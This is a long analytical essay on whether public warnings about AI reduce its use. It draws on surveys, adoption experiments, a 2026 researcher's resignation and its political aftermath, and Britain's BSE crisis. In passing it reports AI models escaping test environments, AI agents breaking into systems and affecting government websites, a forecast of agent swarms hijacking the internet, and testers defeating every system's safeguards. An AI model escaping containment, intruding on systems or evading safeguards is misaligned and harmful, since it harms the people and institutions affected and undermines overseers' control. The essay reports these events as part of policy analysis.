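A warning that persuades a manager to turn down an AI tool may affect a whole team rather than one person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 ordinary users hear a warning and 2 percent of them, or 20 people, stop using AI. If 100 managers with teams of ten hear it and 5 percent postpone a new tool, 50 people go without it.

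Senior executives can order a company to adopt AI, but they depend on managers to put it into practice and report how well it works. Merritt and colleagues cite a study of football factories in Pakistan, where workers misled the owners about a technology that would have cut costs, and few factories adopted it. A manager with doubts about AI can slow its adoption in a similar way without openly refusing.

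The managers in the experiment said what they would do, but nobody tracked their teams afterwards, so it does not show that managers have this power over AI. Some employees use chatbots without asking anyone, and executives can replace a manager who resists. The case for calling managers gatekeepers therefore depends partly on research into other technologies.

A warning could also advise managers to adopt the tool with precautions, such as asking the supplier for test results or keeping a person in charge of important decisions. The video presented evidence of a harm without any such advice, so the most obvious response was to hold back.

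### From beliefs to actual use

The managers' actual adoption may fall less than their intended adoption. If the gap between intentions and behaviour were as wide as in the studies reviewed by Webb and Sheeran and by Conner and Norman, a fall of 0.40 standard deviations in intended adoption would become a fall of about 0.13 to 0.22 in actual adoption. The gap could be wider or narrower for decisions about software.

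For *The Adoption of ChatGPT*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) invited 100,000 workers in Denmark to take a survey between November 2023 and January 2024. The workers came from 11 occupations, including teaching, journalism, accounting and software development. About 18,000 gave complete answers, and roughly 6,000 of them completed a second survey two weeks later.

The workers estimated whether ChatGPT could halve the time needed for each of six tasks in their occupation. The researchers then showed a randomly chosen group what experts thought, with a short explanation for each task. The control group saw only a summary of its own answers.

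The information narrowed the gap between the workers' beliefs and the experts' by 15 percent. For example, a worker who thought ChatGPT could halve the time for two of the six tasks, when the experts said four, would typically move to 2.3. More than half of this effect remained two weeks later. But the workers who had seen the experts' views were no more likely than the control group to have used ChatGPT in those two weeks.

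Women's beliefs changed more than men's at first. The gap narrowed by 22 percent among women and 9 percent among men, and women became more likely to say they would use ChatGPT. But they did not use it significantly more in the following two weeks, and most of the change in their beliefs had faded by then.

Workers gave practical reasons for not using a tool they believed would save them time. Of these workers, 43 percent said they needed training and 35 percent said their employer restricted its use. Fewer than 10 percent said they feared being replaced or becoming dependent on the technology, although customer service staff mentioned these fears more often. Of the workers who thought ChatGPT could halve the time a task took, only about 23 percent planned to use it within two weeks, according to the version published later that year, *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing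 inequalities among workers* (2024).

Warnings may still affect use, and they may change behaviour more readily than encouragement does. The Danish workers received good news, and acting on it often required training or an employer's permission. Stopping requires neither, so an employee who hears something alarming about a chatbot can stop using it at once, much as many British women stopped taking the pill in 1995.

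The study was also unlikely to detect a small effect. Workers with a higher opinion of ChatGPT were only slightly more likely to plan to use it, so a 15 percent change in beliefs would probably not raise use by much. The study also still relied on people's own reports of their use, although a report about the past two weeks is better evidence than a prediction.

The barriers that the Danish workers described are another reason to consider managers, who often decide who gets training and which tools staff may use. A warning that makes a manager more cautious may reduce AI use among employees who never heard it or did not believe it.

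The most useful experiment would warn some randomly chosen employees or teams and then count how often they logged in to an AI tool over the following months. A trial listed in the AEA RCT Registry (2026), where economists register experiments in advance, compares messages about lost jobs, biased algorithms and privacy among 3,000 to 4,000 online workers and freelancers, many of them in poorer countries. It tests the kind of warning that the Danish study lacked, but it again measures willingness to use AI rather than actual use.

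### Rising concern and rising use in the United States

National surveys do ask people about their actual use of AI. Pew Research Center (2026) asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. McClain and Park (2026) report in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that the share who were more concerned rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2026. Pew surveyed 3,488 adults in June for the latest figure and published it in August.

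*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that chatbot use also grew quickly, from 33 percent of adults in the summer of 2024 to 49 percent in February 2026. About a quarter of adults used chatbots every day. The table uses Pew's figures for ChatGPT because they cover a longer period.

| Year | More concerned than excited, all adults | More concerned than excited, under 30 | Use ChatGPT, all adults |
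|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | – |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 34% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 44% |

In 2026, Pew changed its questions about use from whether people had ever used ChatGPT to whether they use it. The ten-point rise in the last year is therefore approximate, but the change in wording is unlikely to explain why the share has more than doubled since 2023.

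Concern and use rose largely at different times, so these figures do not prove that people ignore warnings. Almost all the growth in concern among adults as a whole came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT was becoming popular and Geoffrey Hinton and others were issuing their warnings. Concern has barely changed since then, while use of ChatGPT has more than doubled.

Even if both had risen together every year, warnings might still have slowed the growth in use. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that 55 percent of adults would have been using chatbots in 2026 if nobody had warned about AI. The actual figure of 49 percent would then mean that warnings had deterred 6 percent of adults, or more than 15 million people, and the chart would still show a steep rise.

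Lu and colleagues could estimate how many people would have taken antidepressants without the FDA's warnings because they had several years of earlier records and a fairly definite date for the warnings. Neither exists for chatbots. ChatGPT had been public for only about half a year when the extinction statement appeared, and many people have issued warnings since. The products also improved and spread into other software over the same period. In February 2026, 60 percent of adults said they read the AI summaries above search results, which people may see without deciding to use AI.

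National averages also don't show how many worried adults use AI. Nationally, 52 percent of adults are more concerned than excited about AI and 49 percent use chatbots, so the two groups could in theory be almost entirely separate. Among adults under 30, the figures are 55 percent and 66 percent. If the February and June surveys are comparable, at least a fifth of adults under 30 must belong to both groups.

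A person may reasonably think AI is bad for society and still find a chatbot useful at work. In the February survey, 40 percent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, but only 31 percent expected it to affect them negatively. Thirty percent of all adults said chatbots helped their productivity, and 5 percent said chatbots hurt it. Someone who worries about job losses may feel more pressure to learn the technology, and refusing to use it would do little to save anyone's job.

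The surveys also do not rule out that warnings keep some people away. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Why don’t people use chatbots?*, asked people who never used chatbots about five possible reasons. Lack of interest was the most common, at 83 percent, but 79 percent cited concern about their personal information and 76 percent did not trust chatbots to be accurate. The press and regulators have warned about both of these immediate harms, so some of these people may have responded to warnings. Others may have had a bad experience or disliked the idea. Pew did not offer AI's wider dangers, such as lost jobs or extinction, as a reason, so the survey cannot show how many people avoid chatbots because of them.

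Two-thirds of the people who did not use chatbots said they were unlikely to start within a year. If they have little interest in AI anyway, a warning does them less harm than it would do a regular user. Deterrence probably does the most harm to people who would have used AI often and well, but they cannot be identified from Pew's figures.

### Using ChatGPT can make it seem less threatening

Using AI can also affect how concerned people are about it. In July 2023, for *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) asked 1,041 working-age British adults to improve an email about a workplace dispute, judge two opposing arguments and answer questions about a difficult text. They encouraged about half of the participants, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the rest to work without it.

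Afterwards, people in the ChatGPT group were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to see AI as a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some of its uses. They were 5 to 8 points more likely to think AI would benefit people like them or had more benefits than drawbacks. They were no more afraid of losing their own jobs than the control group, but they were more supportive of government retraining programmes. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that these participants expected to do well themselves but thought others might need help.

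This complicates any comparison between concern and use. If warnings make people more worried while experience with chatbots reassures them, the two effects could cancel out and leave average concern in a national survey unchanged. That may partly explain why Pew's figures have changed so little since 2023, but the surveys cannot confirm it.

The experiment also suggests that adoption could weaken support for caution. Someone who spends half an hour editing emails with ChatGPT learns that it is useful for emails but very little about whether a future system might help criminals attack a power grid. They may still become less willing to limit AI. A warning that puts people off chatbots might preserve some of that support, but those people would lose the benefits of using them. That would be a bad trade-off if the same warning could win support among people who kept using AI.

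The British result may not apply to people who encounter AI now. All the participants already had ChatGPT accounts, although 23 percent said they never used them, and they answered right after the tasks. *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (University of St.Gallen, 2025) cautions that ChatGPT was still new in mid-2023 and that people may feel more at risk as companies use AI more widely.

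Experience with chatbots may not be enough to reassure young Americans about AI. Adults under 30 are more likely to use chatbots than any other age group, yet the share who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39 percent in 2024 to 55 percent in 2026, according to McClain and Park. Over the same two years, the share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 to 73 percent. Enjoying a chatbot probably does little to ease someone's worry that AI will make their first job harder to find.

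## The September 2026 resignation and the quarrel over who may warn

In early 2026, Jensen Huang repeatedly argued that talk of doom scares people away from useful work on AI. Huang runs Nvidia, which makes the chips behind most advanced AI models. In September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning that drew more than 100 million views, and within a week the heads of the leading AI companies were calling for slower development. The warning was the closest thing yet to a real-world test of mass warnings about AI, but too much else happened in the same weeks to isolate its effect. The resignation also started a quarrel over whether the people who build AI should be the ones to warn about it.

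### Huang's complaint

Huang said on the podcast *No Priors* in January that respected people had done "a lot of damage" by telling stories about the end of the world. He argued that when 90 percent of the messaging is pessimistic, people become too scared to make the investments that would make AI safer and more useful. He also thought it too simplistic to dismiss either the optimists or the pessimists entirely, according to TechSpot. When asked at an Nvidia conference in March how Anthropic could have better handled its difficult contract talks with the Pentagon, Huang praised the wish to warn people about what the technology can do and added, "Warning is good, scaring is less good" (Bloomberg Law, *Nvidia's Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering*, 2026).

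By May, Huang was worried about graduates' careers. In an interview reported in *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'* (Ma, 2026), he said it would be hurtful to talk graduates out of becoming software engineers if the United States then needed more of them than ever. He supported guard rails for AI but called it "ridiculous" to scare people into believing that AI will threaten humanity's existence, destroy democracy or eliminate half of entry-level jobs. He blamed chief executives who think they know everything. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has made the prediction about jobs.

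Huang is talking about warnings that deter investors and students rather than users. His claim about students is plausible. Managers in the experiment by Merritt and colleagues planned for fewer staff after a two-minute video about AI replacing workers, and a graduate choosing a career might react similarly. Ma adds that demand for software engineers is rising, according to the hiring site Indeed. Avoiding the profession would then be a mistake, but this doesn't show that a warning has led anyone to avoid it. Huang also uses his example, which concerns a warning about jobs, against warnings about extinction, but a student who hears that AI may kill everyone has no particular reason to choose nursing over software.

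He gives no rule for telling a warning from a scare. Judging by his examples, he seems to count statements about what AI can already do as warnings and forecasts of mass unemployment or extinction as scares. By that standard, someone could report that AI agents had broken into another company's systems, but could say little about a catastrophe before it happened.

Huang also has a commercial interest, because Nvidia sells more chips when AI companies build faster. Nvidia has also clashed with Anthropic over Anthropic's push for tighter limits on chip exports to China. In the January interview, Huang said that company heads who ask for regulation are "deeply conflicted" and are advocating for themselves, but he has a conflict too when he asks for less alarm. That does not make him wrong, but his word alone is weak evidence that warnings scare investors away.

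### Five days in September

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, which he had joined four months earlier. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and racing to build self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities and can make itself better.

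Coxon's argument was narrower than that phrase suggests, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. Researchers who see the hazards, he argued, carry on because they believe a competitor would go faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not make such a decision alone.

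Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that his posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. VandeHei and Allen's *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (2026) reported 142 million views by Thursday morning. View counts overstate readership, because one person can add several views and many people scroll past without reading. Even so, probably few warnings about AI have reached so many people so quickly.

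The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade above 10 percent. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger, and the press reported his reply as agreement. But he kept his job, and he did not go so far as to say, as Coxon had, that neither company was acting responsibly.

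On Wednesday evening Coxon told the news site Axios that he had given up his equity in order to leave, and that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). By then members of both parties had responded. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, described a blind race to build a "death machine". Representative Ted Lieu, also a Democrat, renewed his push for a kill switch, and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, invited colleagues to a briefing on AI's dangers. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who had been among the loudest advocates of beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were necessary. Cruz's statement is the most telling, because Lieu and Sanders already wanted limits on AI.

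On Saturday 12 September, AI company leaders joined in. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay at 10 a.m. Washington time arguing that the industry must slow the pace at which it makes its models more capable. Elon Musk wrote an hour later that Amodei was right. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30, and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay's direction but left the details open. Berkowitz presents Musk's support as a change for him, although Musk had signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause. This time, all four wanted development to continue more slowly, and none called for a halt.

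Amodei himself worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The time frame makes his warning closer to a testable forecast than most AI warnings are. But he wrote only that a swarm "could be capable" of this, so a year without an attack would not show that he was mistaken.

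Coxon may not have prompted the whole sequence of events. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, cautions that Amodei's essay was not necessarily a direct response to Coxon, and Amodei may have started it before the resignation. OpenAI had also said in August that it would slow work on its newest model because of cybersecurity concerns.

### Promises in place of laws

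The clearest commitment from that Saturday was Amodei's promise to give independent evaluators much the same access as employees, including offices, badges and company laptops. Altman said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Such a promise is fairly easy to check because it specifies what evaluators will receive. Altman also said his company did not need to wait for legislation before addressing AI safety.

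Outsiders have a harder time judging whether either company slowed down, because they don't know how fast it would otherwise have gone. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the whole thing was a bid for "regulatory capture" (rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain) or an election stunt. He and others also argued that a slowdown would let China catch up. Amodei had partly conceded this in the essay, writing that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows.

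Congress did little. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that President Trump dismissed the efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy" on Monday 14 September, and that House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to him. House Democrats met privately to discuss AI the next day, and Sanders scheduled his briefing for 16 September. Republican Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation into OpenAI during the week of the resignation, but it concerned the Hugging Face break-in. Another Republican senator, Rick Scott, asked why anyone expected Congress to manage AI when it had not passed a budget.

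Two weeks later Trump took up a milder version of the idea. On 29 September he and representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI signed an agreement at the White House. Huang signed for Nvidia. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", meaning that no one can enforce it in court, though its text states that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, concludes that the United States will stick to self-regulation.

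Coxon had argued that companies should not make these decisions by themselves. Three weeks after he resigned, the companies had promised to be more careful but were still making the decisions.

### A three-point rise

Reuters and the polling company Ipsos had been asking Americans about AI's effect on society since March, so they could compare answers from before and after the resignation. The share who thought the effect was negative rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in a poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, the highest so far, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026).

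A three-point rise in a sample of that size is about 38 people. The September poll has a margin of error of 3 points, and if August's was similar, the margin on the difference between them is about 4 points, so the rise could be chance. The question was also a poor match for the warning, because it was about the effect AI was already having. Someone Coxon had convinced that AI might kill everyone by 2030 could give the same answer in both months.

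Other polls from these weeks show what the public thought but not how much opinion had changed. Reuters found that 55 percent thought slowing AI development would be good and 13 percent thought it would be bad. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, which is close to what the company heads had asked for. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) described a Politico poll in which most people believed AI could destroy humanity, and Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) put the share who saw such a risk at about two-thirds.

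Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found at the end of the month that 73 percent of respondents were concerned about a threat to human survival, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said that people worried much more about humans using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity. Critics of the 2023 statement had argued that talk of extinction crowds out other fears, but concern about misuse was evidently still strong in September 2026, when any such effect should have been likely to appear. One poll can't show what people would have said without the warning.

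Differences in wording between polls can also make opinion appear to change when it has not. In October another poll found that a majority of Americans saw AI as bad for society, compared with 39 percent in the September Reuters poll. This gap may not reflect a steep rise within weeks, because about half of the people in the Reuters poll were unsure or did not answer. A question that pushes such people to choose will produce a larger negative share even if nobody has changed their mind.

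Between 2023 and 2026, concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42 to 61 percent among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45 to 44 percent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The rise among liberals had three years to develop, so attributing much of it to the resignation would require better evidence. In a poll of 18 to 21 September, 53 percent of Democrats but only 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Cruz and Hawley may therefore have been more concerned about those risks than their own voters.

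None of these figures isolates the effect of the resignation. Coxon posted his warning after a summer in which both OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that their models had escaped from test environments. An election was eight weeks away, and opposition to data centres was spreading. Amodei's essay came four days after the warning, and by the time of the September poll, 69 percent of respondents had followed the news about companies wanting to slow down. There was no group of Americans who had missed all this and could serve as a control.

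Counts of chatbot users or new subscriptions would be better evidence of deterred use than polls, but they would not show what caused a change either. A fall in September could be a response to Coxon, to Amodei or to the break-in, and a rise could reflect a better product.

Investment gives only a rough check on Huang's fear. OpenAI announced that week that it would not sell shares to the public in 2026. Altman said it had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suspect that the real reason the companies are interested in a slowdown is how quickly they are spending money. Rugaber and colleagues report that technology firms were still putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres and equipment at the end of September. That spending shows no sign of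 investors taking fright, but companies commit such sums well in advance, so three weeks is too soon to expect one.

### Danger as a sales pitch

Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", evidently expecting people to think it was. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, accepts that the risks may be real but argues that such a warning can also be an advertisement. Serazio, who chairs the communication department at Boston College, reasons that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that no technology could be more powerful than one that might end the species. A customer may conclude that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can certainly answer emails. On this view, the warning helps to sell AI whether or not the speaker intends it to.

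Serazio also points out that the 2023 pause letter sounded much the same, and that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed it. He is right, but ChatGPT was gaining users quickly at the time, which was reason enough to invest. The evidence on customers goes against the theory. Warnings lowered planned use in the experiments by Brodeur and colleagues and by Merritt and colleagues, even though a message that AI can replace workers also makes it sound powerful. Serazio's own study of more than seventy television commercials for AI also fits the theory poorly, since it found themes such as efficiency and empowerment. When the companies pay for advertising, they seem to prefer subjects such as book clubs and fan letters to warnings of catastrophe.

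Investors may react differently, since they are buying a share of future power rather than help with a letter, but no experiment has tested this. If the September warnings were a pitch to investors, the pitch had serious drawbacks. The warnings came with calls in Congress for a ban on superintelligence, and VandeHei and Allen describe the companies as in "full panic" over the public's dislike of AI.

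The charge fits some speakers better than others. Coxon gave up his equity and left the industry, so he had little to gain, although he had been at Anthropic for only four months and the sacrifice may have been smaller than it sounds. Hubinger still works there, but a company trying to impress buyers would be unlikely to announce that it has no plan for controlling its future product. Amodei has more to gain. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused him of making a case for ending open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. After the essay, an Anthropic executive called for compulsory testing, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one, and for blocking sales of the most advanced chips to China.

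An older and more troubling version of the charge is that people who warn about AI end up speeding its development. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that AI could kill everyone, had done more than anybody to accelerate the field and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 and have presented their company as the more responsible one. Each company that set out to build AI more safely also became another competitor in the race Coxon described.

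If this is right, a warning could make the outcome worse even if it deters no users. The evidence is thin, though. Altman may have been teasing a critic, and people also found AI companies for other reasons, including money and curiosity. Others might have built the same systems a little later. The mechanism also requires listeners with the skill and capital to start an AI company, so it applies more to warnings to a few hundred engineers and investors in the 2010s than to a post that 100 million people see.

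The best reply to the sales-pitch theory came from critics of the companies. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that campaigns against AI in surveillance and warfare, published *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) two days after Amodei's essay. Its director, Evan Greer, said that people can't really trust anything "these self-interested billionaires" say but should believe them when they say the technology is dangerous. She wanted Congress to listen to independent experts and the communities most affected, and to write rules that don't undermine open-source models or entrench the largest companies.

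This position distrusts the speakers but accepts what they say, which is consistent because a motive to exaggerate makes a statement weaker evidence without making it false. The motive hardly matters where outsiders can check the facts, as METR did with the Hugging Face break-in. It matters a great deal for a claim like Amodei's forecast about the next 6 to 12 months, which depends on his judgement and on models the public has not seen.

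### "They were hiding the ball"

Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reports that by late October lawmakers and White House advisers saw the AI industry's leaders as a political liability. Even officials who favoured AI wished that its company heads would keep quiet and build their products safely, as they thought the heads of other industries did. They complained that the executives switched between promising prosperity and predicting doom, sometimes in one appearance, and so turned a difficult debate about regulation into a moral panic.

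However, the people Curi quotes by name don't all want silence. Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, seems to, since he wrote to Amodei to complain of "panic-inducing commentary". Senator John Curtis, also a Republican, thought the companies were bad at explaining AI's value. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, said that nobody should trust billionaires to decide how to keep the public safe, an objection that would still apply if Altman stopped giving interviews. Murphy, who had spoken of a death machine in September, now urged his party to make the industry's political money an election issue.

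Administration officials also complained that Anthropic had told them too little. Amodei had attended the White House meeting at the end of September without mentioning safety incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. The company told US officials about them on Thursday 8 October, nine days after the accord, and published a blog post the following evening. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete, and was working with a government task force that was still developing a process for reporting incidents.

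Both accounts may be accurate. A company that reports an incident before understanding it may mislead people, and no settled federal process specified how long Anthropic could take. But Amodei was at the White House to discuss AI safety with the president, and he could easily have said that Anthropic was reviewing some incidents. Settling the dispute would require knowing what he and his staff already knew on 29 September, which neither side has made clear in Curi's account. Publishing the blog post on a Friday evening made matters worse. Curi reports that regulators had noticed how often Anthropic and OpenAI released important news at weekends, and wondered whether the companies were trying to avoid attention or were merely inexperienced.

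Anthropic then lost more trust over a draft AI safety bill. The draft would have overridden some state laws, something the company had broadly opposed, and it defined a catastrophe as an incident causing at least 50 deaths. A senior Anthropic official walked back parts of it. The company says it opposes overriding state laws unless strict federal rules replace them. California's law also defines catastrophe partly by a number of deaths.

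### Whether company heads should keep quiet

Officials were therefore asking Amodei to say less about the end of the world and more about what his models had done to government websites. These requests are compatible, and together they are better advice than "shut up". The recipient of an incident report can act on it, for example by repairing a website or checking others for the same weakness. A general warning of extinction from a company head now adds little to what the public has already heard from Hinton, Coxon and hundreds of others. Participants in Engagious's focus groups also responded better to a plain account of the break-in than to the executives' worries.

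VandeHei and Allen note that Amodei and others had issued similar warnings for years, yet Coxon, a junior employee, drove the national conversation. He may have been more believable because he had given something up, or he may have been lucky in his timing. Either way, his reach also suggests that the public would probably have missed little if executives had left the prediction of catastrophe to people with less commercial interest in AI.

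Complete silence would be worse, for two reasons. First, the companies' staff may know of a danger before any regulator could, because they work with new models for weeks before release and see early results from the next ones months ahead. If the heads of the companies say nothing, junior staff will find it harder to speak without resigning. Second, a chief executive can commit the company to action as well as warn. When Amodei publicly committed Anthropic to outside evaluators, Altman matched the commitment within hours, and reporters and rivals could later check whether they had kept their word. An anonymous briefing to officials would have put less pressure on either of them.

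The comparison with other industries also overlooks their reporting rules. Nick Reese, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security, told ABC News that success in AI should be measured as airlines measure it, by the absence of crashes. Airline bosses can say little about crashes without leaving the public uninformed, because the law makes them report accidents and independent investigators publish the causes. By October 2026, AI companies had signed a voluntary accord and two of them had promised to let in outside evaluators, but the government was still working out how companies should report incidents. Until there are firmer requirements, a rule that company heads stay silent would mostly keep the public from hearing about incidents that only the companies know of.

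## When one official body warns and another promotes

A government wants people to adopt AI and also has to protect them from it, so it can face the same conflict as a company head who both warns about AI and sells it. One solution is to give the two jobs to separate bodies. The promoting body can then leave some dangers for the other to describe. Whether this is acceptable depends on which dangers it leaves out and who is relying on what it says. Official silence went badly wrong in Britain's beef crisis of 1986 to 1996, when one ministry had both jobs.

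### Beef, 1986 to 1996

The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food supported British farmers and shared responsibility for the safety of what they produced. In November 1986 its veterinary laboratory identified a new, fatal brain disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), which newspapers later called mad cow disease. It resembled scrapie, a sheep disease that had never been known to harm people. In December a senior scientist at the laboratory wrote in a confidential note that a cattle form of scrapie would have severe repercussions for exports and possibly for humans.

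During the first half of 1987, officials restricted what government vets could disclose about BSE. The ministry did not consult the government's chief medical officer about the risk to people until March 1988, about 16 months after the laboratory had identified the disease. In February 1989, a working party under the Oxford zoologist Sir Richard Southwood concluded that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health, but added that the implications would be extremely serious if this was wrong.

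The government took that second possibility seriously in its rules. In 1988 it banned the cattle feed made from animal remains, which was spreading the disease, and ordered farmers to hand over sick animals for slaughter. In November 1989 it banned brain, spinal cord and other high-risk organs from human food. In public, however, ministers emphasised how unlikely the danger was. In May 1990 a pet cat died of a similar disease, which suggested that BSE could spread to other species. That month the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a hamburger in front of the cameras, and the chief medical officer said everyone could eat beef safely.

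On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told the House of Commons that doctors had found a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, in ten people aged under 42. The most likely explanation was exposure to BSE before the 1989 ban. Beef sales fell sharply, and within a week the European Union banned British beef exports. The new disease has since killed 178 people in Britain.

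### What the Phillips Inquiry found

A public inquiry led by a senior judge, Lord Phillips, reported in October 2000 that the government "did not lie to the public about BSE". Ministers and officials sincerely believed the risk was remote and were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist over-reaction. The inquiry nonetheless judged that the "campaign of reassurance was a mistake". When Dorrell made his announcement, people felt betrayed and lost confidence in what the government told them about other risks too.

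The inquiry rejected the common assumption that the ministry had played down the danger to protect farmers. It found that the ministry had no policy of favouring producers at consumers' expense. If that is right, a conflict of interest was not the main cause of the reassurance. Officials with no stake in the beef trade could have made the same mistake, because it required only believing that the danger was small and fearing that the public would panic.

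The silence also weakened the precautions. Phillips found that nobody had properly told the people carrying out and enforcing the safety measures about the possible risk to humans. In 1995, inspectors who visited slaughterhouses unannounced found many breaking the rules, and some carcasses still had pieces of spinal cord attached. Slaughtermen are likely to be less careful with offal if they think the rules are merely fussy than if they know it might kill someone.

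Ministers seem to have thought they had to choose between reassuring people and frightening them away from beef. They could instead have announced that scientists thought the danger unlikely, but that it would be terrible if real, so the government was removing the riskiest organs from food. Some people would have stopped eating beef. Others might have pressed slaughterhouses to remove the organs properly, which would have reduced the risk for everyone who still ate beef.

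### A separate agency for food

Before he became prime minister in 1997, Tony Blair asked the nutrition scientist Philip James to design an independent food agency. James's proposals led to the UK government's January 1998 white paper (a formal policy proposal), *The Food Standards Agency*, which set out plans for an agency at arm's length from government and "independent of sectoral interests". When the agriculture minister, Jack Cunningham, presented it to Parliament, he said there was widespread support for separating responsibility for food safety from sponsorship of the food and farming industries (Hansard, 1998).

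The UK Parliament wrote the separation into law in the *Food Standards Act 1999*. Under the Act, the new agency's main objective is to protect public health from risks connected with food, and otherwise to protect consumers' interests. The Act also allows it to publish its advice, including its advice to ministers. According to the UK government's explanatory notes, the agency has to act proportionately and take account of risks, costs and benefits.

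Ministers were less clear about how far they would let the agency go. According to Hansard, the food safety minister, Jeff Rooker, assured an MP in March 1998 that ministers could give the agency orders only if it appeared to be breaking the terms under which it worked. FWi's *FSA will be envy of the world* (1998) reports that ten weeks later he told a conference the agency would not be allowed to "denigrate or undermine British producers". These promises are hard to reconcile, because an honest warning about beef in 1990 would have undermined British producers. The main objective in the Act does not bar the agency from undermining producers.

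The government set up the Food Standards Agency without waiting for Phillips's findings, which came out six months after the agency opened in April 2000. A separate agency is a better remedy for a conflict of interest than for a fear of causing panic. Separation was also not entirely new, since the Department of Health was already a separate department in 1990, and its chief medical officer joined in reassuring the public.

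Even so, the new arrangement improved on the old one in two ways. First, the agency could publish its advice even if another part of government would rather it didn't. Second, the agriculture ministry could promote British beef without implying anything about its safety, as long as shoppers knew that warning them was another body's job. When the ministry was in charge of food safety, shoppers could reasonably assume that it would mention any serious danger in beef, so they could take its silence as reassurance.

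Splitting duties between official bodies can leave people unsure who is responsible. In 2010 the government moved some of the agency's duties in England, including labelling that did not concern safety, to two departments. After inspectors found horsemeat in products sold as beef in 2013, the National Audit Office, which checks public spending, reported that the split had caused confusion about who was responsible for what.

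### Britain's two messages about AI

The British government wants people to use more AI. It also founded the AI Security Institute, in November 2023, which tests advanced AI for dangers. The institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, as techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) notes, and the same department is responsible for spreading AI through the economy.

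The AI Security Institute's main public account of the dangers is its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 and drawing on two years of tests. The UK government factsheet *AI Security Institute* (2025), issued the same day, lists the areas covered: cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, the strength of safeguards, and AI's influence on people. The Institute's testers could get around the safeguards of every system they tried, though some now took much longer to defeat than others.

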